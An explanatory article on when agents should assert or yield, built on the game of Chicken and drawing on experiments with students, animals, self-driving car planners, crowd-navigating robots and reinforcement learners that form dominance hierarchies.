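# When an AI Agent Should Assert Itself and When It Should Defer

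## What do asserting and deferring mean, and when is each the better choice?

Agents that share a road, a market or a computer often want the same thing at the same moment, when only one can have it. An agent asserts when it presses its claim by, for example, going first, holding its price or keeping its lock on a file. It defers, or yields, when it lets the other agent have the thing. Deferring to someone's opinion is different, because two people can share an opinion. Economists and biologists worked out the basic theory, which applies to people, animals, firms and computer programs because it depends only on what each party stands to gain or lose and what each expects the other to do.

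Two cars approach a narrow gap from opposite ends, on a street where parked vehicles leave room for one. Each driver can drive on or wait. If only one drives on, that driver gets through at once and scores 5 points. The one who waits loses the gap and some time, and scores -2. If both wait, neither has won or lost the gap, and each scores 0. If both drive on, they collide and each scores -10.

| Payoff to the first driver | Second driver yields | Second driver asserts |
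|---|---|---|
| First driver asserts | T = 5 | P = −10 |
| First driver yields | R = 0 | S = −2 |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order, T > R > S > P, makes this a game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Biologists call the same game hawk-dove, where the hawk asserts and the dove yields. Researchers still use the game. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) presents it as two cars at an intersection, each choosing to stop or go. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses it to measure how readily a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, escalates or concedes as the risk of mutual loss grows.

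In Chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so a player has to predict the other's move before choosing their own.

### The yield threshold

Let q be the probability that the other driver yields. Asserting brings T with probability q and P with probability 1 − q. Yielding brings R with probability q and S with probability 1 − q. Asserting is therefore the better choice when

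qT + (1 − q)P > qR + (1 − q)S.

Moving the terms in q to one side gives

q(T − R) > (1 − q)(S − P).

On the left is the advantage of asserting if the other gives way, weighted by the chance of that. On the right is the damage from asserting if the other does not. Solving for q gives the yield threshold:

q > (S − P) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

For the two cars, the threshold is 8 / (5 + 8) = 8/13, or about 62%. A chance just over 50% isn't enough, because a clash does more harm than winning the gap does good.

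With these payoffs, asserting scores 13q − 8 points more than yielding on average, so the choice hardly matters near the threshold. If the other driver is certain to yield, waiting scores 5 points less than going. If the other driver is certain to drive on, going scores 8 points less than waiting.

### When both drivers reason this way

The other driver is making the same calculation, so q is not fixed the way the chance of rain is. The usual starting point for such problems is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The gap has two obvious equilibria, one in which the first driver goes and the second waits, and one in which they do the reverse, but the drivers have no way of knowing which one they are in.

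In a third equilibrium, both drivers follow the same strategy, yielding with probability 8/13 and asserting with probability 5/13. Each then faces a q exactly at the threshold, so both actions are equally good and neither driver has a reason to change. This mixed equilibrium works poorly. Both drivers assert in 5/13 × 5/13 of encounters, or about 15%, and both wait in another 38%. The average payoff is −10/13, or about −0.77 each, while two drivers who took turns would average (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5.

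Still, the mixed equilibrium may describe what happens when agents have nothing else to guide them. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) uses it as the reference point for agents without a shared signal, and people have also reached it in the laboratory. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had groups of students (12 in most sessions) play hawk-dove continuously for two-minute periods, switching freely between the two actions. Each player earned 15 for asserting against a yielder, 9 if both yielded, 3 for yielding to an asserter and 0 if both asserted. The formula gives a yield threshold of one third for these payoffs, so two thirds of play should be assertive in the mixed equilibrium. When everyone played against everyone else, the share of assertive play reached that level within seconds and stayed close to it. The groups earned about 55% of the maximum possible.

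The data suggest that many students specialised, some mostly asserting and others mostly yielding, in proportions that left the two actions about equally profitable. They did not have to choose at random to reach this result. This fits how *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) interprets mixed strategies. Every player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it. For a driver at the gap, q describes the driver's uncertainty about the person in the other car.

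Aumann also asks why a player should expect the other to play its part in a Nash equilibrium. The first player's belief makes sense only if the second holds a matching belief, which in turn makes sense only if the first does. This circularity is even harder to resolve when there are several equilibria. The drivers need something outside the payoffs that both can see.

### Signals

Suppose a traffic light at the gap shows green at one end whenever it shows red at the other, and each driver expects the other to obey it. The driver with the green light can set q at 1, well above 62%, and should go, while the driver with the red light can set q at 0 and should wait. Both drivers follow the light out of self-interest, so collisions stop. If each end gets green half the time, the drivers average 1.5 points, the same as when they take turns.

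This kind of arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. Chance picks a combination of actions, each player learns only its own part, and no player can do better by deviating while the others keep to their parts. In Aumann's version of Chicken, where each player gets 6 if both yield, a device that sometimes tells both to yield gives each an average of 5, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium.

Correlated equilibria can also be worse than having no signal at all. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested this with a game that pays 9 for asserting against a yielder, 7 each if both yield, 3 for yielding to an asserter and 0 for a clash. The yield threshold is 60% and the mixed equilibrium pays 5.4. The experimenters announced how often each combination of recommendations would come up, then privately recommended an action to each player. Whether to obey is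 again a matter of comparing q with the threshold:

| Recommendations | q if told to assert | q if told to yield | Does obeying pay? | Average payoff if both obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nash": one asserts, one yields | 100% | 0% | Yes | 6 |
| "Good": as above, but both yield a third of the time | 100% | 50% | Yes | 6.33 |
| "Bad": both assert a fifth of the time, otherwise one does | 67% | 0% | Yes | 4.8 |
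| "Very good": both yield four fifths of the time | 100% | 89% | No, if told to yield | 6.8 |

Under the "very good" scheme, a player told to yield can be 89% sure that the other will yield too, and so does better by asserting. The scheme fails because it is generous to both players. The "bad" scheme is stable in theory, although it deliberately makes players clash.

The subjects were more selective than the theory predicts. They typically followed recommendations only when these formed an equilibrium and also paid better than the Nash equilibria, and under no scheme did they always follow them. Much of the disobedience seems to come from doubt that the other player would follow their own recommendation. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, found that people were reluctant to follow some recommendations when playing with other people, but could reach the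 intended equilibrium when their partners were robots that always obeyed. This held even when a human collected the robot's earnings, which counts against the idea that subjects disobeyed because they cared how much the other person earned.

### Conventions

Most gaps have no traffic light, but there is often some difference between the parties that both can observe, such as who got there first. A convention turns that difference into a signal, so the first to arrive goes first. In *Spontaneous Order*, Sugden (1989) describes a Yorkshire fishing village that had an unwritten rule like this for driftwood after a storm. Whoever was first onto a stretch of shore after high tide could take the wood. A convention needs little enforcement once people expect it. Sugden points out that British drivers keep to the left even when they are breaking the law against drunk driving.

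The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, explained why such a difference can settle a contest even if it is unrelated to who would win a fight or who needs the prize more. They called it an uncorrelated asymmetry. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when a whole population follows it, a rare individual can't do better with another one. Where fights do serious harm, "assert if first, yield if second" is stable, because anyone who breaks the rule either fights an opponent who will not back down or gives up a prize they could have had without a fight. "Yield if first, assert if second" is stable for the same reason, so the theory explains why there is a rule but not which rule it will be.

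Two cases in their paper show animals using arrival order. Male hamadryas baboons hold females as long-term partners. The primatologist Hans Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer then let the second male in, the second male avoided a conflict. Kummer later repeated the trial with another female and swapped the males' roles. The first to arrive again kept her, so a fixed difference in strength between the two males cannot explain the results.

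The other case shows what happens when both parties believe the rule favours them. Swallowtail butterflies in California compete for hilltops, and a stranger normally retreats when the occupant challenges him. A researcher named Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in darkness on the days between. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought at length and damaged each other. This is a clear illustration, but it rests on one pair of butterflies and a personal communication to Maynard Smith and Parker.

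Less dramatic misreadings can also do serious damage. Suppose drivers at the gap follow "first come, first through", but each independently misjudges who was first 10% of the time. In 9% of encounters, both think they were first, and they collide. The average payoff falls from 1.5 to 0.33, which is still better than the mixed equilibrium. The rule stops working if the rate of misjudgement rises above about 26%, because a driver who believes he was first can then no longer be 62% sure that the other will wait.

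Parker and Rubenstein's *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* adds that either rule is stable only if breaking it would lead to a damaging enough fight. In the gap example, P must stay below S. If bumping into the other car were less bad than waiting, the latecomer would drive on regardless of the rule.

A convention can also emerge without anyone proposing it, and it can be harsh on one side. Oprea and colleagues ran a second treatment with the same students and payoffs, but split each session into two groups and matched students only with members of the other group. They did not announce the change, and the screen gave no obvious clue to it. Even so, one group came to assert more and the other to yield more, until the difference in assertive play reached about 60 percentage points. Efficiency rose to 77%, but inequality rose too.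 The Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone earns the same, went from close to zero to 27.5%. Taking turns would have been just as efficient as fixed roles and would have shared the gains, but nothing in the students' situation prompted them to do it.

### Three kinds of power

The two drivers have so far been interchangeable. Real parties usually differ in power, and differences in power change the calculation in several places.

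The most obvious difference between the parties is in their stakes, or what each would lose in a clash. Suppose one vehicle is a lorry that would lose only 3 points in a collision, and the other is a bicycle whose rider would lose 100. The lorry driver's yield threshold drops to 1/6, about 17%, and the cyclist's rises to 95%. If each sees an even chance that the other will give way, the lorry driver should go and the cyclist should yield. Unequal stakes like these can also tip a whole population towards one convention rather than the reverse.

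A party's position is what it can fall back on, and its effect depends on when the fallback becomes available. If a driver who waits can easily take another street, the driver loses less by yielding, so S rises and so does the threshold. Maynard Smith and Parker predict the same pattern in animals: escalation should be more frequent where an animal that loses a territory has little chance of finding another. They admit that the evidence for this is unclear. In bargaining, the fallback more often becomes available after talks break down. A seller with a second buyer waiting loses little if that happens, so P rises and the threshold falls. If that seller would lose 3 points where another would lose 10, the threshold is 17%, the same as the lorry's. An outside option can therefore make an agent either more or less willing to give way.

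Ability affects who would win a fight, and therefore when each side should assert itself. Maynard Smith and Parker give the stronger contestant a probability x of winning a prize V and a probability 1 − x of suffering an injury D, so a fight is worth xV − (1 − x)D to it on average. Suppose V = 10, D = 20, and two contestants who both yield share the prize evenly. If they are equally strong, each does better by asserting itself when the other is more than 50% likely to yield. If the stronger one wins 60% of fights, this threshold falls to 29% for the stronger and rises to 62% for the weaker. Both would still lose on average from a fight, so "the weaker one takes the prize" is a stable convention, as is "the stronger one takes it". Maynard Smith and Parker call the first kind of rule paradoxical and think it unlikely in nature. If the stronger one wins 80% of fights, it does better by asserting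 itself whatever the other does, so the paradoxical rule is no longer stable.

Status belongs with ability because people often take it as a sign of ability, but it can affect who defers even when it doesn't reflect ability. A title or an expensive car may leave all four payoffs unchanged and still raise q, because others expect its owner to assert and so make way. Status is then an arbitrary cue like arrival order, except that it tends to favour the same party every time, while the first to arrive can change. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that if fixed bodily features such as skin colour settle contests, some individuals will usually have the favoured role and others will not.

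### Calibration and its three faults

An agent over-asserts when it asserts but deferring was better, and over-defers when it defers but asserting was better. "Better" here means better given what the agent could have known. If a driver goes when there is a 90% chance that the other driver will yield, and the other driver doesn't, the first driver has had bad luck. To find out whether something is wrong with the agent, one has to look at many encounters and identify where the error arises.

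The error may lie in the forecast. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) uses a definition of calibration that Dawid gave for weather forecasters, who are calibrated if it rains on a fraction p of the days when they put the chance of rain at about p. For the gap, other drivers should yield in about 70% of the encounters where the forecast was 70%. A driver who forecasts 75% when the true figure is 50% will go, and will lose 1.5 points per encounter compared with waiting. A driver who forecasts 50% when the true figure is 75% will wait, and will forgo 1.75. Calibration in this sense is a minimum requirement. If half of all drivers yield 90% of the time and the other half 30%, a constant forecast of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but a driver who relies on it will wait for everybody, including the half who yield 90% of the time.

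An accurate forecast does not help an agent that compares it with the wrong threshold. An agent that goes whenever the other driver is "more likely than not" to yield will go at 55%, where waiting is better. If its designers entered the payoff for a collision as −100 when it was really −10, the agent will wait whenever the probability of yielding is below 95%, and at a true 90% it gives up 3.7 points on average. The right threshold also depends on whose payoffs count. If the driver at the gap gives the other party's payoffs the same weight as his own, a collision has a total payoff of −20 and a smooth passage has a total of 3 whoever goes first, so the threshold rises to 23/26, about 88%. Whether an agent should use 62% or 88% is an ethical question that data about other drivers cannot answer.

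The remaining fault lies in the norm. A lorry driver might take every gap, regardless of who arrived first, because cars make way for lorries 95 times in 100. His forecast and his threshold are both correct, and the car drivers are right to wait, given what they expect of lorries. But the rule they are all following is open to objection.

Better forecasting will not remove this fault. Foster and Vohra prove that if both players in a repeated game make calibrated forecasts of each other, and each chooses its best immediate reply, their play settles into the set of correlated equilibria. They also prove that in almost every game, calibrated players can reach any correlated equilibrium. Taking turns at the gap and "lorries always first" are both correlated equilibria, so players who predict each other perfectly can be stuck in either.

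A driver can correct a bad forecast or a bad threshold alone, but changing a norm takes more than one driver. If cars normally give way to lorries, a car driver who refuses to give way gets a collision, and a lorry driver who stops for a car ends up waiting because the car has stopped too.

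## How can an agent tell whether the other will yield?

The calculation at the gap treated q, the chance that the other driver yields, as a fixed number. That works if both drivers commit at the same instant. But usually each can watch the other approach, and a driver is more likely to stop if he sees the other car moving into the gap than if he sees it hanging back. So the first driver has to estimate both q(go), the chance that the other yields if the first driver goes, and q(wait), the chance that the other yields if the first driver waits.

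With the same payoffs as before, going is worth 15q(go) − 10 on average and waiting is worth 2q(wait) − 2. Going is the better choice when

q(go) > (8 + 2q(wait)) / 15.

The threshold falls from 62% to 53% if the other driver never yields to a waiting car, and rises to 67% if the other driver always does.

The forecast can change a lot even though the threshold changes little. Suppose other drivers yield 80% of the time to a car that goes and 10% of the time to a car that waits. Going then earns an average of 2 points, and waiting loses an average of 1.8. A driver who has gone in half of his encounters has seen others yield 45% of the time. If he compares that average with the 62% threshold, he waits. If he keeps waiting, the average falls towards 10%, which seems to confirm his choice but mostly reflects his own habit of waiting.

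The useful forecast is how the other will respond to a particular action by the agent. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) phrases this question for a self-driving car as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

Past encounters can mislead an agent about whether others will yield, even when they are split by what the driver did. People often go because they have seen something, such as a flash of headlights inviting them through. In a log of human driving, others might yield to 95% of the cars that go, but they would yield far less often to a car whose sensors miss the flash and which goes without one. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing an action and setting it from outside. Both give the same forecast if the agent takes account of its own action and the full state of the scene,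 and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. An ordinary prediction model can then learn the right forecast from enough data, but more data of the same kind won't help if something hidden does influence both.

### The freezing robot

A robot that ignores its own effect on people can stop for good. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem. The robot forecasts each pedestrian's path separately, as if the robot were not there. The further ahead it forecasts, the larger the area where each person might be, and in a crowd these areas soon cover every path forward. The robot then stops or makes a long and sometimes dangerous detour.

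Trautman shows in his doctoral thesis (2012) that more precise forecasts of each person are not enough to get a robot through a crowd. Even if the robot knew every path exactly, people walking shoulder to shoulder would leave it no opening, although they would make room for someone who walked up to them. The opening appears only when the robot approaches, so forecasts that leave out the robot cannot predict the opening.

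In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a joint forecast instead. Their program multiplies together separate forecasts for the robot and each person, along with a factor that is small for any set of paths in which two parties come too close. The sets that remain likely are those in which everyone adjusts their path slightly. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most likely set, then repeats the calculation with new observations.

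Over about three months, the researchers recorded 488 runs in which the robot had to cross six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. An operator stopped the robot, and counted the run as unsafe, if it came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. With separate forecasts, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, often because the robot crept along the walls to keep clear of people. With the joint forecast, 19% of 108 runs were unsafe. A simpler joint forecast used less information about where people were heading than the separate forecasts did, yet only 28% of its 89 runs were unsafe, so accounting for people making room improved safety more than knowing where they were going.

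Another program moved the robot only when it could guarantee that the robot would stop in time. It was always safe, but it could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Doorway signs warned people about the robot, and the operator stayed within a few metres of it, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. These conditions were the same for every program, so the comparison between programs is more reliable than the absolute rates.

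### Planners that count on a reaction

Cars have the same difficulty when they merge. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that assumes the human driver will pick the best action given what the car does. They estimated what the human wants with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The planner computes the human's best response to each possible plan, then selects the plan with the best outcome for the car given that response. In one of their examples, a car that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind, while a car that expects the human to brake merges ahead. The planner also produced moves that nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at an intersection to get the human to go first.

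This approach can make the car too assertive, the opposite of the frozen robot's problem. If the planner assumes that the car always acts first and the human responds, the simulated human will usually brake to avoid a crash, so the car may count on people yielding when they won't. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues point out this bias and try to reduce it in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026). Their planner generates many candidate paths for the car and uses a model trained on real driving to predict several ways the surrounding traffic might respond to each. If the other driver fails to give way in some of those predictions, the planner penalizes the path for the collision risk. In simulations, this was safer and more efficient than planning around fixed forecasts.

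A car that relies on another vehicle's reaction will sometimes get none. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) extracted nearly 12,000 interactions from six collections of recorded traffic and looked at when each vehicle changed speed. In one collection, where vehicles' paths crossed or converged from different directions, both vehicles changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 44% of cases, and one clearly changed speed first in 49%. Even when one vehicle changed first, the other did not always show a measurable response. These measurements don't capture the lights and gestures that drivers also use.

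A planner can also work without deciding in advance who leads. In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) compute plans for both vehicles together. For any pair of plans, their program adds up how much each driver could gain by switching plans while the other driver's plan stays the same. When the total is zero, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The program searches for such a pair in under 50 milliseconds, fast enough to use while driving. The team tried it on a test track, in an autonomous Renault Zoé that met a human driver at an intersection.

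The two encounters they describe involved little conflict. In one, the human cleared the intersection before the car arrived, and in the other, the human was still far away when the car crossed. The program also handles only two vehicles. A more basic problem, which the two drivers at the gap also had, is that the car can find an equilibrium without knowing which one the human has in mind. The human may not be reasoning that way at all. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, stresses that drivers' strategic thinking has limited depth.

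### What goes into the forecast

In a controlled test, position was the strongest cue to which driver would yield. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people drive towards a point where two lanes became one. Neither driver had right of way, and a crash delayed both by 20 seconds. They varied the cars' starting positions and speeds, but always so that the cars would collide if neither driver reacted. When neither car had an advantage, each went first about half the time, and the drivers took longest to settle the order. According to their fitted model, a car on course to reach the merge four metres ahead, at equal speed, went first about 99% of the time.

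Speed is harder to interpret. When the projected lead at the merge was the same, the faster car tended to go second, because in most trials it had started further back. A planner that treats speed alone as a sign of assertiveness would often predict the wrong order in these encounters.

Right of way helps only if people know the rule and follow it. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked 50 drivers in New York how they decide whether to yield. Of these, 92% mentioned who arrived first, 72% the direction the other car was turning and 60% its speed. Only 8% mentioned the formal rule that, when two cars arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. Most believed that a car turning left should yield to one going straight, whichever car was on the right.

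Drivers also signal by how they move. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that every change of speed or position conveys something about a driver's intentions, even if the driver doesn't mean to communicate. They modelled drivers who both send and look for such signals, and fitted the model to lane changes recorded on real roads. When drivers had to change lanes, the model's prediction error was up to 20% lower than that of a model without communication. Modelling how drivers read signals contributed more than modelling how they send them.

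Cues of power are useful when they reveal what the other party stands to lose. A party yields when its own forecast falls below its yield threshold. An observer who knows nothing about that forecast, and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, should expect the lorry driver from the earlier example to yield 17% of the time, the cyclist 95% and an ordinary driver 62%. Evidence about position or past behaviour should soon outweigh these starting estimates. Signs of status are weaker cues, because they predict yielding only to the extent that people treat those who show them differently.

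### The car's style changes the answer

The 50 New York drivers also took part in an experiment that shows how much a forecast depends on the agent making it. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and used a real steering wheel and pedals to drive through an intersection with yield signs and no traffic lights, where they met one of three types of self-driving car. The first type never yielded, the second always yielded, slowing to a crawl as it approached, and the third was responsive, using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to go. The cars looked identical and matched the human's speed so that both would arrive at about the same time. Every driver met every type in four layouts, in random order.

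Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed the recordings. In one layout the two cars approached from opposite directions, both turning left, and the right of way was ambiguous:

| Type of car | Human went first | Human yielded |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 3 of 50 | 94% |
| Responsive | 30 of 50 | 40% |
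| Always yields | 36 of 49 | 27% |

Across all three types of car, people yielded in 54% of these encounters, but that average does not describe any one type. With the payoffs from the gap, a car that relied on the average would wait, although people nearly always yielded to the car that went. The experimenters set each car's behaviour themselves, so hidden cues such as a flash of headlights cannot explain the differences. Forecasts learned by one style of car may therefore fail in another. A company that trains its forecasts on trips by a cautious fleet will find that people seldom yield, and may conclude that caution was right.

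Drivers who didn't give way to the never-yielding car risked a crash, so the 94% figure doesn't mean that people were happy to yield. One participant reached the intersection first but let the car through, and complained afterwards that such driving makes everything unsafe.

The drivers' unofficial rule about left turns may also have affected who went first. With the responsive car, when both cars were turning left or both were going straight, the human went first in 35 of the 50 encounters where they had formal right of way and 17 of the 50 where they didn't. In another layout, the car with formal right of way was turning left and the other was going straight, so the two rules conflicted. In that layout, the human went first in 17 of 25 encounters with formal right of way and 17 of 25 without it. The groups are small, and the responsive car's own decisions affected every outcome.

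To describe how people drove during these encounters, Broaddus and colleagues fitted what they call a response map:

u = w₁ · (human's recent positions) + w₂ · (car's recent positions) + b.

Here u is how hard the human accelerates or brakes, on a scale from −1 to 1. The positions cover three seconds and stop half a second before the moment the map predicts, to allow for reaction time. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are chosen to minimize the squared error. The researchers fitted a separate map for each combination of layout, type of car and order of crossing that had enough data, 31 in all. In 19, the human brakes as the car comes close, waits, and accelerates once it has passed. Others depend on the type of car. In one layout, people braked for the yielding and responsive cars but accelerated behind the never-yielding one, which would soon be out of the way.

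When the researchers tested each map on encounters left out of the fitting, the mean squared error was always below 1, which they compare with a possible maximum of 4. This is a weak test, because a map that always predicted u = 0 would also have an error of at most 1. The maps also cannot forecast who will yield, because each covers only encounters in which the human went first or only those in which the car did. The simple counts in the table are more useful for estimating q(go).

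A simulator cannot show how people behave when a mistake could injure them. The participants were also young, averaging 27, and all came from one city. Perhaps most importantly, each met a given type of car only four times and could not recognise it. On real streets, people could learn over months that a certain make of car always stops, and take advantage of that. Li and colleagues note that human drivers may already bully cautious self-driving cars. The experiment also does not show whether people would keep yielding to a car that never yields.

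### Working out what kind of driver it is

People differ from one another too, and what a driver has just done is evidence about what they will do next. In the earlier example, half the drivers are patient and yield 90% of the time, and half are pushy and yield 30% of the time. A driver who cannot tell them apart forecasts a 60% chance that the other will yield, which is below the 62% threshold for going, and so waits. For simplicity, we assume that both types yield at these rates whatever the first driver does, so the threshold stays the same.

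Now suppose the other car slows down early. Patient drivers do this in 80% of encounters and pushy drivers in 20%. Bayes' rule weights each type by how well it predicted the evidence:

P(patient | slows) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The new forecast is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, so the driver should go. If the other car had kept its speed, the forecast would have dropped to 42%. A driver who always waits averages −0.8 points per encounter, while one who responds to the other car's speed averages 0.27.

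The forecast also depends on the starting belief. If the first driver had assumed, perhaps from the look of the other car, that only one in ten such drivers is patient, the same slowing would have raised the forecast to just 48%, and he would still wait. He would need a second, independent sign of patience to change his decision. Two readings of the same slowing, taken a moment apart, are not independent, and a program that treats them as independent will become too confident.

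An agent can also act to get better evidence. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had a car estimate a human driver's style or level of attention during the encounter. The method assumes that people usually choose actions that serve their goals but sometimes err, so each observed action makes some styles more likely than others. The car could choose actions that revealed more, such as inching forward at an intersection to see whether the human would let it through. This worked significantly better than passive estimation. Mustafa and colleagues get similar probing without an explicit reward for information, because uncertainty about the other driver already lowers a plan's score.

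A car that sorts drivers into types needs to predict how each type would react to each action the car might take. The same 50 people yielded to one car 94% of the time and to another 27%, so a single yielding rate per person would be misleading.

Probing can also confuse the other person. In the simulator, people felt more hesitant with the car that crept towards the intersection than with the other two cars, and one participant called it "pushy aggressive" because its intention was so unclear. Another participant told Yang and colleagues about meeting Waymo's self-driving cars at hilly intersections in San Francisco, where both vehicles would stop for up to 30 seconds, each apparently waiting for the other.

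## How do agents trained by trial and error learn to assert or to yield?

An agent can learn when to go without estimating q. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. It doesn't need a model of the other driver or a table of payoffs.

Whether a learner comes to assert or yield can depend on how the other driver behaves. Suppose it keeps meeting a driver at the gap who always goes. The learner scores −10 if it goes too and −2 if it waits, so it learns to wait. If the other driver always waits, the same program scores 5 for going and 0 for waiting, so it learns to go.

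If both drivers are learning, a small early difference can decide the roles. Let a and b be the chances that the first and second drivers assert. Asserting earns the first driver 5 − 13b points more than yielding, which is the earlier 13q − 8 with q = 1 − b. It earns the second driver 5 − 13a more. The simplest kind of learner adjusts its chance of asserting in proportion to this advantage, so the difference a − b changes in proportion to

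(5 − 13b) − (5 − 13a) = 13(a − b).

The difference in how often the two drivers assert grows faster as it gets larger. If the first driver asserts 40% of the time and the second 37%, asserting is 0.19 points better than yielding for the first and 0.20 points worse for the second. The first driver then asserts more often and the second less often, until one always goes and the other always waits. The mixed equilibrium, in which both assert with probability 5/13, lasts only if their probabilities never differ.

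*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) found that when two simulated agents learned to play Chicken without taking each other's learning into account, one came to assert every time and the other to yield every time. Small differences in their starting settings determined which one asserted.

The same thing can happen when agents have to find their way as well as choose who goes first. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) put two identical learners on a 64-by-64 grid. Each had to reach the side opposite its starting point, and their paths crossed either head-on or at right angles. They received a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for every moment before arriving.

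The agent that happened to find the reward first learned to go straight across, while the other learned to step aside in the head-on version and wait in the crossing version. This surprised the researchers at first, because the set-up was symmetric and they expected both agents to go slightly out of their way. But once one agent reliably gives way, the other gains nothing by swerving. The paper doesn't give the number of training runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

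### From pairs to pecking orders

In a larger group, each agent can have a different role with each partner. Biologists call a stable pattern of these roles a dominance hierarchy, or pecking order, after the hens in which they first described it. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) looked for such hierarchies among learning programs, using the same payoffs as at the gap.

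The researchers trained 300 separate populations of six agents. In each round, the six split into random pairs, and each pair played Chicken once. Every agent had its own neural network and could observe only its opponent's identity, given as a number. They counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of asserting in their encounters was more than 55 percentage points higher.

The populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, and none appeared more than three times. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 random draws from these would give about 245 distinct rankings. The order therefore seems to be set by chance in early encounters, as it was on the grid.

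However, only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If each of the 15 pairs had settled its roles independently by chance, about 98% of the hierarchies would have contained one. Cycles were probably rare because an agent uses the same network for all its opponents, so learning to assert against one makes it more likely to assert against the others, though the experiment did not test this. Animals show a similar "winner effect".

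In a perfect ranking, the agents' average payoffs per encounter, from top to bottom, are 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2. The group averages 1.5, the same as if everyone took turns. Only the last agent does worse than the −0.77 it would average in the mixed equilibrium, though the fifth does only slightly better. The last agent cannot improve its position alone, because asserting leads to a clash, which works as a punishment even though nobody programmed it as one.

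Such an order forms only if agents know whom they are facing. Rachum and colleagues varied how often they replaced the opponent's number with a random one, from never to always, and trained ten populations at each setting. The more often they replaced it, the less the two agents in a pair differed in assertiveness.

A hierarchy can also persist after most of its members are replaced. The researchers moved experienced agents into new populations and filled the remaining places with untrained ones. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' relationships with one another matched those of the agents they had replaced, with a median fidelity of 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

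Two experienced agents can pass on relationships in which they take no part. Each treats a newcomer as it treated the previous holder of that number. A newcomer in a high-ranking place finds that others yield to it, learns to assert, and probably carries the habit over to the other newcomers. In a perfect ranking, at least one of the two experienced agents ranks between a given pair of newcomers half the time. If the newcomers get those relationships right and the rest by chance, they reproduce 75% of the old relationships among themselves, close to what the researchers measured.

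These results come from one learning algorithm at a slow learning rate. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another. Rachum and colleagues also found similarities between the agents' hierarchies and those of mice, but they had picked the learning rate that gave the closest match, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

### Teaching the other side to yield

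If learners yield to anyone who always asserts, a programmer can exploit them with an agent that never learns. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, called such a strategy Bully. Bully works out the opponent's best reply to each action it could take, chooses the action that gives it the best outcome after that reply, and repeats that action in every round. In Chicken, this means always asserting.

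In this version of Chicken, an agent scored 3.5 for asserting against a yielder, 3 if both yielded, 1.5 for yielding to an asserter and 1 if both asserted. After long training, Bully, which always asserted, averaged about 3.37 against learning programs. The learners had in effect given in completely, and Bully fell short of 3.5 only because they still chose at random in 10% of rounds and so clashed with it in 5%. When two learners played each other, the pair mostly averaged about 2.5, because one ended up asserting and the other yielding.

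Bully works only against a partner that adapts. Two Bullies clash every time and earn 1 each. Littman and Stone point out that this makes learning a game of Chicken, in which each side does best to hold off learning until the other has adapted.

A less aggressive strategy, Godfather, yields as long as the other player yields and answers an assertion by asserting in the next round. Against a learner that could remember its own last move, Godfather averaged about 2.95, close to the 3 that each player gets when both always yield. A learner without that memory could not connect the punishment with what it had done, and Godfather did slightly worse against it.

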